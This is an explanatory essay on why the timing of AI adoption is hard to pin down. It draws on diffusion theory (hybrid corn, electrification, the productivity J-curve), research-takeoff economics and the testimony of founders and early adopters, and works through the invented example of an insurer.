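# Why the timing of AI adoption is hard to pin down: uneven uptake and the evidence on takeoff

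## What is being timed: capability, adoption and takeoff

The timing of AI adoption is the question of when businesses will put artificial intelligence (AI) to work and when that will change how much an economy produces. Most of the current debate concerns large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code. They reached a mass public in late 2022, when OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then founders, economists and statistical agencies have disagreed widely about how far the change has gone and how soon the rest will follow. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but a good part of it arises because people are putting dates on different events.

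In late 2026, AI models are highly capable and a great many people use them, though mostly lightly. One measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes successfully half the time. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) put the horizon for software tasks at about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. They found that it was still doubling every several months in mid-2026. AI also contributes to research. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, cite the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about how fluids move. Progress is fastest where success is easy to check. Results on open-ended work are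 more mixed, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading systems wrote in a first trial. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch. Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about a quarter of US businesses, in the Census Bureau figures that Kent Applied charts in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, to 88% of the organisations in Stanford HAI's report.

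### From a capable model to a growing economy

Soto and colleagues describe a sequence that economists associate with technologies on the scale of electricity: capability improves and costs fall, then firms adopt and invest, and productivity and employment statistics move only after that. For any one kind of work the sequence has six stages, and the answer to "When will AI reshape business?" depends on which stage is meant. First, a model becomes able to do the task. A firm then gets access to the model, its staff use it regularly, and the firm reorganises the work around it. After that, the firm produces more for the same effort, and finally enough firms do this that the national economy grows faster.

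Tests of AI models measure whether a model can do a task, but passing one doesn't show that deploying the model would be cost-effective. Soto and colleagues distinguish technical feasibility from cost-effective deployment. To hand a model a whole workflow rather than a single task, a firm has to connect it to the firm's own systems, which is often expensive and hard for outsiders to observe. The firm then also pays each time it uses the model.

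A developer can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in one day, but people take longer to start using it. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor wrote that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

The adoption rate is the share of firms or workers who use AI at all, by a stated definition and over a stated period, while depth of use is how much an adopter uses it, in hours, tasks or spending. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar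 gap, with 69% of firms using AI but executives averaging 1.5 hours of use a week.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of an economy. For a disruptive technology, this may also require firms to change who does what, and sometimes requires changes to laws and professional norms. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human guidance, are at an early stage of diffusion. Stanford HAI found that their deployment was in single-digit percentages in nearly every business function in 2025.

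Output comes next. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise just because workers have more equipment, so economists also calculate total factor productivity, which is the output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a year, hours worked by 1% and capital by 4%, and that wages make up two-thirds of national income. Labour productivity has grown by about 2%. Total factor productivity has grown by 1%, which is the 3% output growth minus two-thirds of the growth in hours and one-third of the growth in capital. The difference matters for AI because data centres are capital. A country that builds many of them can show rising output per hour before its firms have found better ways of working.

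A technology can also raise the level of output without making growth permanently faster. Some labour-saving inventions speed up growth only while they spread. Once everyone has them, output per hour stays higher but growth returns to its old rate. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because most sectors use it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. Carollo and colleagues think AI has all three traits and will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity. They also find that its effects so far are small and that most of the transition is still ahead.

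### An insurer's five adoption dates

Marlow Mutual is an invented insurer with 400 claims handlers. Language models could summarise a medical report tolerably well before Marlow took any steps to use them, so the date of capability has already passed when the example begins.

| Date | What happens at Marlow | Why someone could call this adoption |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The marketing team pays for 30 chatbot subscriptions | The firm has bought an AI product |
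| December 2025 | The firm first answers "yes" to an official survey question about AI | The firm reports that it uses AI |
| May 2026 | Most claims handlers use a model every working day to summarise reports and draft letters | Use is regular and part of the core business |
| February 2027 | An AI agent settles small water-damage claims alone, and handlers take the large and disputed ones | The firm has reorganised the work |
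| Late 2028 | Claims settled per hour worked rise clearly above their earlier trend | The firm produces more with its staff's time |

Each date matches either a measure of adoption in actual use or a real economic question. The St. Louis Fed, in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), counts firms that pay for an AI product or service, so it would have counted Marlow in 2023.

The survey date is odd because it reflects a change in the question's wording. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Marlow's marketers had been drafting brochures with a chatbot all along, which arguably didn't count under the old wording but plainly did under the new one. The firm therefore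 became an adopter in the statistics without changing anything it did.

A simple calculation helps explain the two and a half years between daily use and higher output. If a claim takes five hours of staff time, one of them spent reading and writing, a model that halves that hour saves thirty minutes, so claims per hour could rise by about 11% at best. If the handler then spends the thirty minutes waiting for a surveyor's report, claims per hour do not rise at all. Pass-through is the part of a gain on one task that reaches a team's or firm's final output. Soto and colleagues suggest weak pass-through as one reason experiments find clear gains on tasks while national figures barely move. At Marlow, pass-through stays low until the 2027 reorganisation removes some of the waiting.

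It could be true both that Marlow adopted AI in 2023 and that in 2027 it still had nothing to show for it. Benaich (2026) says in *AI adoption in 2026* that there is no single AI adoption rate. There is no single adoption date either, and Marlow's dates are more than five years apart.

### Economic takeoff and research takeoff

People who expect AI to change things quickly often speak of a "takeoff", which can mean two different events. One is an economic takeoff, in which AI causes economic growth to rise far above its historical rate and stay there. Soto and colleagues show that spending on data centres, equipment and software already adds to measured US growth, but a construction boom does not count as a takeoff, because that spending is investment in AI and not yet output that firms gain by using it.

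A research takeoff is AI progress that speeds itself up because AI does a growing share of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) deals with the extreme form, in which years of AI progress take months or less. A laboratory can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, without waiting for Marlow Mutual or any other outside customer to adopt it.

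Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a loop sustains itself. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Suppose efficiency rises by 1% while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. What happens to the pace of further improvement? Part of the response is direct, since past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. The rest runs through AI: better algorithms give more capable models, and more capable models help to find the next improvements. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ for the pace at which it improves, C for AI capability, and ε for the percentage response of one quantity to a 1% rise in another. Progress then accelerates by itself if

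ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

To use invented numbers, if the direct response is 0.4 and the response through AI is 0.5, they add up to 0.9, and the growth rate of efficiency declines unless the laboratory adds people or chips. If the response through AI is 0.7 instead, the sum is 1.1, and each round of progress makes the next one proportionally faster.

This condition depends on the ability to improve algorithms, not on the economy outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues give that ability a separate symbol from the broad capability that raises economic output, so the first could accelerate without the second. A computer can check whether a program trains a model with less compute. Whether Marlow treated a disputed claim fairly is much harder to score, so models may improve at such work more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call the clean split a strong simplification, since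 progress on narrow tasks could spill over into other work. That spillover would need its own evidence, because faster research at a laboratory doesn't show whether insurers settle more claims per hour.

The inference also fails in the other direction. If thousands of firms reorganised around today's AI models, national output could rise strongly with no change in the pace of AI research. Higher output does, however, pay for more chips and data, which improve the models. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens at individual AI companies, whose growing revenue buys more computing power, but they expect the larger loops through the whole economy to be slower. They therefore left the economic loops out of their rough calculation, which covers only the research loop. They found that in September 2026 the research loop was not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself,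 though it appeared to be strengthening.

### Rapid transformation and gradual spread

Most public argument about timing sets two expectations against each other. (Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has named a gloomier possibility, as the Richmond Fed reports: adoption stays minimal and the investments never pay off.)

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set out the rapid view in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take only one to three. He expected changes in business to lag behind. He described one fast exponential for the capability of models and another, downstream of it, for their diffusion into the economy, which he called "fast, but not infinitely fast". A large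 company has to put a new tool through legal, security and compliance checks, its leaders have to justify the spending to managers below them, and the tool then has to reach thousands of staff. Start-ups do all this many months sooner. Amodei thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive a year or two after the "country of geniuses" exists. He allowed that it could take five years, though he was sceptical that it would take that long.

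Narayanan and Kapoor hold the gradual view. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are normal, meaning that it is transformative but depends on people and organisations that change at their own speed. They distinguish the invention of new methods, innovation (building products on those methods), adoption by a person or firm, and diffusion through society, and argue that each has its own speed limits. Earlier general-purpose technologies took "decades, not years" to diffuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but that human and organisational change will still do more to set the pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself.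 Even then, he sees no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Both sides expect a delay between what models can do and what the economy gets from them, but they disagree about whether better models would shorten it. Amodei thinks models can remove some of the obstacles, for example by rewriting old software that stands in the way, although someone still has to tell them to. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles are regulation, work habits and knowledge that organisations have never written down, and that a more capable model does not remove them. At Marlow Mutual, the question is whether a much stronger model in early 2027 would bring the 2028 date forward, or whether that date depends on the regulator and the claims managers.

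## Theory: why useful technologies spread slowly and unevenly

Much of the economics of diffusion goes back to *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), a study of how American farmers took up hybrid seed. The seed yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed and was available in the Corn Belt from the early 1930s. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn with it by 1936, but those in parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. *Hybrid Corn* set out to explain such gaps by fitting the same kind of S-shaped curve to the adoption figures for each state and district.

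### The S-shaped curve

In a typical district the share of corn land under hybrid seed crept up for a few years, climbed fastest around the halfway point and then levelled off. The logistic function describes this path:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here s(t) is the share using the technology in year t, K is the ceiling at which that share settles, t₀ is the year in which it reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the speed of adoption. The share climbs from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years when r is 1 and in eight years when r is 0.5.

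*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) showed that profit largely determined when hybrid corn reached an area, how fast farmers took it up and where its use levelled off. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the districts where they expected to sell most. Good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s, so southern farmers can hardly be blamed for adopting late. Once the seed was on sale, the speed of uptake depended on how much a farmer stood to gain. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so a large farm on rich land gained far more bushels than a small farm on poor land. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt used hybrids on nearly all their corn land. In the low-yielding western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had settled at 30 to 60% because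 hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated fields.

Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. Adoption spread faster than heavy use, much as it is doing with AI now.

### Firms that are right to wait

The economic historian Paul David (2003) points out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that Griliches fitted the curve without explaining why farmers didn't all switch at once. Edwin Mansfield, who studied industrial machinery in the 1960s, offered one explanation, in which a technology spreads rather like an infection because people learn of its benefits from those who already use it. If a share P of firms are users, the chance that a random meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). That chance is small when almost no firms or almost all firms have adopted the technology,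 and the result is a logistic curve. In this account, firms adopt late because they hear of the benefits late.

David thought that many late adopters were making an informed choice to wait. He studied the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that harvested grain in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same however much wheat a farmer grew, so it was worth buying only above a certain acreage. Farmers with big fields bought first. The rest followed once the machine had improved and become cheap enough relative to harvest wages.

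The same arithmetic applies to insurers. Suppose an AI claims assistant costs $200,000 a year to connect, check and maintain, however many people use it, and saves $1,000 a year for each claims handler. It saves money overall for any insurer with more than 200 handlers. Marlow Mutual, with 400, should adopt it now, while a rival with 50 should wait. If the cost falls by 30% a year, the threshold drops to 140 handlers after one year, then to 98, 69 and 48. The rival adopts in the fourth year, and its delay is due to its size rather than ignorance or timidity.

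To get from single firms to the whole curve, one needs to know how firm sizes are distributed. David shows that if sizes follow a particular bell-like distribution (the log-logistic) and the threshold falls at a constant rate λ, the share of firms above the threshold traces out exactly the logistic curve, with

r = β × λ,

where β is larger the more alike firms are in size. The midpoint t₀ is the moment when the threshold passes the median firm. In this simple version everyone adopts in the end. A ceiling below 100% appears if the threshold stops falling, or if some firms have no use for the technology at any price.

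Both accounts produce the same curve, so a chart of adoption can't show which is right. The difference matters for timing because publicity and demonstrations speed up adoption if the obstacle is ignorance, but do very little if it is cost. When cost is the obstacle, the date depends on prices, wages and the quality of the product. The threshold account looks like the better guide here, since few managers in 2026 can be unaware of AI. But knowledge of which claims AI can settle reliably may still spread by word of mouth.

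### Why early figures do not fix the date

Fitting a logistic curve to the first few years of AI adoption is an unreliable way to predict later adoption, because curves with different ceilings can fit the same early data. For example, the two invented curves below both pass through 4% in year 0 and 9% in year 2.

| Year | Share of firms, ceiling 25% | Share of firms, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
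| 1 | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 26.2% |
| 7 | 22.3% | 44.5% |
| 10 | 24.4% | 70.5% |

In year 1 the curves differ by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. A random survey of 1,000 firms has a margin of error of about 1.5 points at that level, so it can't distinguish them. Yet on one curve half of all firms use AI after about seven and a half years, while the other never reaches half. In the first two years the lower curve has the higher r (0.54 against 0.44), so a forecaster who looked only at r would wrongly pick it as the faster one.

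The ceiling becomes visible only when growth starts to slow, around year 3 on the lower curve, and it may still move after that. Griliches warned that better hybrids would raise the ceiling for corn, although a constant ceiling fitted his data well nearly everywhere. AI models change much faster than corn seed did, so a slowdown might mean that adoption is near its ceiling, or just that the next group of firms is waiting for a model good enough for its work.

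### Electric motors and rebuilt factories

Even a correct adoption curve leaves out the time between installing a technology and getting much out of it. The standard example is the electrification of American factories, which David compared with computers in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts from the article that by 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes used electric light and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. Steam still supplied around 80% of that power at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983). By 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors supplied about 78%.

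In a steam-powered factory, a central engine drove the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else, which saved some energy. The larger gains came later, when machines had their own motors and no longer needed to stand along a shaft, so engineers could arrange them in the order of the work. But owners had to pay for the new layout and often a new building, and their staff had to learn to work differently. An owner whose old plant still ran well had good reason to put this off.

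Economists use the term "complementary investment" for what a firm must spend on data, training, software and reorganisation before a new technology pays off. The need for this investment helps explain why technologies spread unevenly as well as slowly. Two factories could buy the same motor at the same price, but the one that already planned to put up a new building could make use of it years earlier.

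### Solow's remark and the productivity J-curve

David was writing for economists who were puzzled that computers did not seem to have raised productivity. In 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow had remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) puts US total factor productivity growth at about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, which is consistent with Solow's remark.

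Some economists blamed the statistics, and others thought that enthusiasts had oversold the computer. Daniel Sichel's version of this second argument is hard to dismiss. Computers and software made up so little of the country's capital that, even growing at 15 to 17% a year, they could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. David argued that the gains were real but would come late, because firms had to rebuild their skills, organisation and equipment around the computer, as they had around the motor.

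Labour productivity did begin to accelerate in about 1996, according to San Francisco Fed work cited in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026), and the wider gains followed some years later. This supports David's account but is far from proof of it. NBER's *The New Economy in Historic Perspective* (2000) summarises the case that computers and the internet still fell short of the inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity. These comparisons also involve a selection effect, because people compare AI with electricity and computers, which both eventually raised productivity. A technology that was never going to do so would also have shown no effect in the productivity statistics in its early years.

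In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use the idea of a delay to explain how productivity is mismeasured when firms adopt a new technology. Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours a week and produce 100 units. The firm adopts AI and moves ten of those hours into cleaning up its data, retraining people and redesigning its procedures. It now produces 90 units from the same 100 hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten hours also produce an asset, a better way of working, but the national accounts count few assets of this kind as output.

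When the rebuilding is finished, all 100 hours go back into production and the new procedures yield 115 units. Measured productivity jumps from 90 to 115, a rise of 28%, although the firm produces only 15% more than when it started. Part of that 15% is the return on the earlier investment, but because the investment was never counted, the statistics include its return in total factor productivity. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, and a chart of measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

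A firm that spends its ten hours a week on a project that fails also produces 90 units. This makes it hard to date anything with the J-curve, because weak productivity figures, or short-run losses at firms that have adopted AI, could precede a boom or mean that the money is being wasted. David allowed for this with computers, warning that some of the investment would go into "blind alleys". The theory also doesn't specify how long the dip lasts. Soto and colleagues say only that measured gains from general-purpose technologies have historically lagged investment by years.

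### Does AI belong with the electric motor?

This history applies to AI only if AI is the same sort of technology. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI most resembles the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb stands for inventions that speed up growth only while they spread, and the dynamo stands for general-purpose technologies. The microscope stands for what the paper calls an invention of a method of invention, which makes research more productive.

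They conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention of a method of invention. The strongest evidence that it is a general-purpose technology is that the models keep improving. The evidence that it is spreading was weaker when they wrote, since a large majority of firms still saw no application for AI in their business. To judge whether it is also an invention of a method of invention, they look at signs that AI helps researchers observe, analyse, communicate and organise.

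This classification is a reason to expect large, lasting effects, but not to expect them soon. Baily and colleagues note that economies have generally taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies. They also allow that generative AI may turn out no more important than earlier advances in computing, which are already part of the historical growth trend.

### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of decades on this history and on arguments about AI in particular, one of which concerns safety. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they review about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are harder to check before use. Their example is a tool from the health software company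 Epic meant to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which comes too late to be much use as an early warning.

Where mistakes do less harm, the argument for slow adoption depends on how organisations learn. Much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten, so developers have to find out what works by trying it, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy rules limit how much firms can share of what they learn. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already captured many of the easy gains and that the remaining bottlenecks are hard to remove. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology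 despite the obvious drawbacks.

The reply *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that impacts arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is right about the evidence. The early part of an S-curve looks gradual whether or not the technology is ordinary, so slow uptake in the first few years proves little. But most of their case is about specific obstacles, and answering it requires showing that AI removes them.

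*Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a chess program that surpassed every human player after only three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars. The cars took about twenty years to develop because each stage had to be proven in painstaking field trials. The slow-diffusion argument is convincing for work like driving, where a system has to learn from real cases and errors have serious consequences, but much weaker for work like chess. Plenty of office work falls between the two, while Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples, hospitals and cars, come from fields that call for caution.

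### Reasons AI could spread faster

The most obvious difference from electricity is that people already own the equipment needed for generative AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 40% of American adults were using it within two years of the first mass-market product. The paper compares this with the personal computer, which had reached only 20% after three years, and the internet, which also spread more slowly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* places this in a longer trend of newer technologies generally spreading faster than older ones.

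Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores hours of use and the price of a PC. Opening a free chatbot is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer in the 1980s, and they think that on some measures AI may have spread more slowly than the PC did. They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. The threshold model helps to reconcile the two sides. People already own phones and laptops, so the threshold for trying AI is close to zero and they have been quick to try it. Reorganising a claims department has a separate threshold, which those devices do not lower.

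AI also takes instructions in plain language. Before ChatGPT, people mostly reached AI models through their own programs or a developer website. Now a claims handler can start using them without training, and some users go on to hand over more of their work. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the share of directive use, in which people delegate a task to the assistant Claude, rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. That is quick for a change in habits, but the data cover only people who had already chosen one company's product, and delegating a task such as writing a letter doesn't by itself change the procedure the task belongs to.

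Soto and colleagues show that the cost of computing power on leading AI chips has dropped steeply, though they warn that memory is becoming a bottleneck. Cheaper computing lowers the threshold and so brings in smaller firms, but firms that expect prices to keep falling may also delay a purchase, as David explains from a model he built with Trond Olsen. Suppose an AI system costs $400,000 to install and would save a firm $100,000 a year. If the firm pays 5% interest and expects the price to fall by 30% within a year, waiting saves it $20,000 in interest and $120,000 on the price. That total of $140,000 is more than the $100,000 it gives up, so it should wait. A year later the price is $280,000, another year's delay would save only $98,000 at the same rates, and the firm should buy. This reason to wait applies to large, one-off installations, not to monthly subscriptions that a firm can cancel.

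AI might help with its own integration, which electric motors could not do. A model that writes code can connect itself to a firm's old software, draft the new procedures and train the staff. If it does this well, it lowers the cost of complementary investment, the part that took decades with electricity. The slow-diffusion argument has no close historical precedent for this, and the comparison with motors seems weakest here. Still, in 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, so integration evidently still needed people. Someone also has to authorize a model's use of restricted data, such as a hospital's records.

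Finally, AI may spread without old firms changing, if new ones take their customers. Baily and colleagues point out that the first companies to use machine learning on a large scale, such as Amazon and Google, had been digital from the start. They had less to rebuild. Nearly ten years passed before machine learning caught on at other firms. A company founded in 2026 can organise its work around AI from its first day and skip most of the transition that Marlow Mutual faces.

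How fast newcomers could displace older firms depends on how much better they are. David describes a model in which firms with lower costs earn more profit and invest it, so they expand faster than their rivals. Suppose AI-based newcomers start with 2% of a market. They would reach half the market in about 21 years if their capacity grew 20% a year faster than that of the older firms, and in a little under ten if it grew 50% a year faster. A software start-up might match or exceed the faster rate. A new insurer first has to get a licence and build up reserves, which limit how fast it can safely grow.

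## Testimony from founders and early adopters

Official statistics on AI adoption arrive late, so much of the public argument about its timing relies on people who already use AI heavily and describe what it has done to their own work. The best-known example is "Something Big Is Happening", an essay that Matt Shumer published in February 2026. Shumer runs OthersideAI, a start-up that makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite. The essay had 65 million views within two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, one of many replies.

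In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shorter version printed in Fortune, Shumer (2026) wrote that he was "no longer needed for the actual technical work" of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. While he was away, the AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and made corrections. He expected the same to happen soon to lawyers, accountants, doctors and most other people who work at a screen, and reported that people who build AI systems estimated it would take one to five years.

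### From software to everyone else's work

Chilson and Frazier (2026) accept much of this in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer that Fortune ran nine days later under almost the same headline. They agree that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but they reject most of what Shumer concludes from it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from software to other work. Code is easy to check, and a founder can release his own app without asking anyone, but Marlow Mutual's claims department has neither advantage. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that the evidence is "almost entirely personal" and that procurement, regulation and liability rules shape how a technology takes effect. This is a little unfair to Shumer, who does mention compliance, liability and institutional inertia. But he says only that they delay the change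 and never estimates by how much, which anyone trying to date the change needs to know.

Shumer's main evidence from outside software is the example of two lawyers. One, the managing partner of a large firm, uses AI for hours every day and expects it to do most of his work before long. The other, a friend, keeps finding reasons why it won't work at his own firm. Shumer takes the partner as a sign of what is coming and the friend as someone who hasn't caught up. But partners who contact an AI founder for advice are already interested in AI, so they are a poor guide to how many law firms are in the same position.

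An early adopter's account can be accurate in every detail and still provide little evidence of when other firms will adopt AI. On the earlier invented curve that levels off at 90% of firms, a firm among the first 4% adopts at least seven years before the typical eventual adopter.

Most of Shumer's dates have not yet arrived, since one to five years from his essay means early 2027 to early 2031. But he also claimed that if AI could more or less do a job in February, it would almost certainly do it near perfectly within six months. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, published in October, 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI-written code, according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026). That is evidence against his claim in the field where it should have been easiest to meet, though many of those developers were probably using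 weaker tools than Shumer's.

### A dated prediction about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. The forecast is hard to score because he didn't make clear whose code he meant. In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and some other places.

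Across the industry, the share of code written by AI had not reached 90% by the deadline. DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, reported in its benchmarks for the second quarter of 2026 that AI wrote more than half of merged code (code accepted into a project). Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* puts the share of AI-written code at nearly 30%. The gap may come from different customers, dates or ways of deciding who wrote a line. Both figures are well below 90%, even though DX's comes from more than six months after the deadline.

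Amodei was right about the direction and about his own company, which he sees firsthand. He also told Patel that the share of lines AI writes is a weak measure, because writing 90% of the code is very different from replacing 90% of the engineers. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which writing code took up only 16% of developers' time. If AI wrote every line instantly and nothing else changed, those developers could produce about 19% more.

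### Early results and pilots

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made one of the most quoted claims from an ordinary business. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from eleven, and expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

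Many commentators went too far in taking this as proof that the project had failed. Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of about 850 agents. Klarna's claim about quality has held up badly. It had said after one month that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, but a month is too short to learn what happens with difficult cases. The comparison of two minutes with eleven is also doubtful if the assistant mostly took the simple questions. Klarna had a reason to publicise good results, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors like companies that can grow without hiring.

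Klarna's assistant was at least serving real customers on a large scale. Many success stories are based on a pilot, a small trial that a firm runs before deciding whether to go further, with the result multiplied by the size of the firm. Suppose 20 of Marlow's 400 claims handlers volunteer for a pilot and save five hours a week each. A manager who multiplies five hours by 400 announces a saving of 2,000 hours a week. But the volunteers were the keenest handlers, and the supplier's engineers helped them. If half of the other 380 end up using the tool and save two hours each, the real total, including the volunteers' 100 hours, is 480, less than a quarter of the announced figure.

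The public also hears about successes more often than failures. Suppose 1,000 firms have AI projects and 100 of them do well. If half of the successful firms talk about it in public and only 2% of the rest do, the public hears 50 success stories and 18 disappointments. Almost three-quarters of the stories are about success, although nine in ten projects did not do well. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms, but accounts of such results seldom spread widely.

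### The claim that 95% got nothing

In July 2025 Challapally, Pease and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project, reported in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Pessimists often cite this figure, which newspapers turned into "95% of AI pilots fail".

The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 questionnaires from senior leaders at industry conferences. None of these samples was random. They counted a specialised AI tool as a success if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so their measure of success also relied on testimony. A firm that never measured a tool's effect would have had little to report, whether or not the tool had helped.

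The 95% also appears to include the 40% of organisations that had never evaluated a custom-built or specialised tool. Of all the organisations, 60% had evaluated one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. Among those that ran a pilot, one in four reached production, which is a failure rate of 75% rather than 95%. General chatbots did better, with nearly 40% of organisations reporting that they had deployed them. If the 5% is based on the 52 organisations in the interviews, it amounts to two or three of them.

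Pessimists can have commercial or institutional interests too. NANDA develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends systems that remember and learn, which is close to what the project works on. This doesn't make the finding wrong. Many firms probably were stuck between trial and routine use in early 2025, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how many, and it doesn't separate failed projects from those that will produce returns in their second year.

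### How people rate their own productivity

Anthropic's study of its own engineers is better documented than most testimony. The company surveyed 132 of them in 2025, interviewed 53 people and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code. Engineers said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were about 50% more productive, according to two product developers writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly. The number of code changes each engineer submitted per day rose by 67%.

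These are employees rating their own employer's product, and they work in a field that suits AI unusually well. It is also unclear how much the extra work is worth. They reported that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. If all these percentages are read as shares of output, an engineer who used to produce 100 units now produces 150. AI helps with 90 of them, and about 24 of those would not have been produced without it. So roughly half of the gain is work that had not been worth anyone's time, such as exploratory prototypes and documentation. Some of it is surely valuable. According to O'Reilly, the rest still takes up colleagues' time for review and testing.

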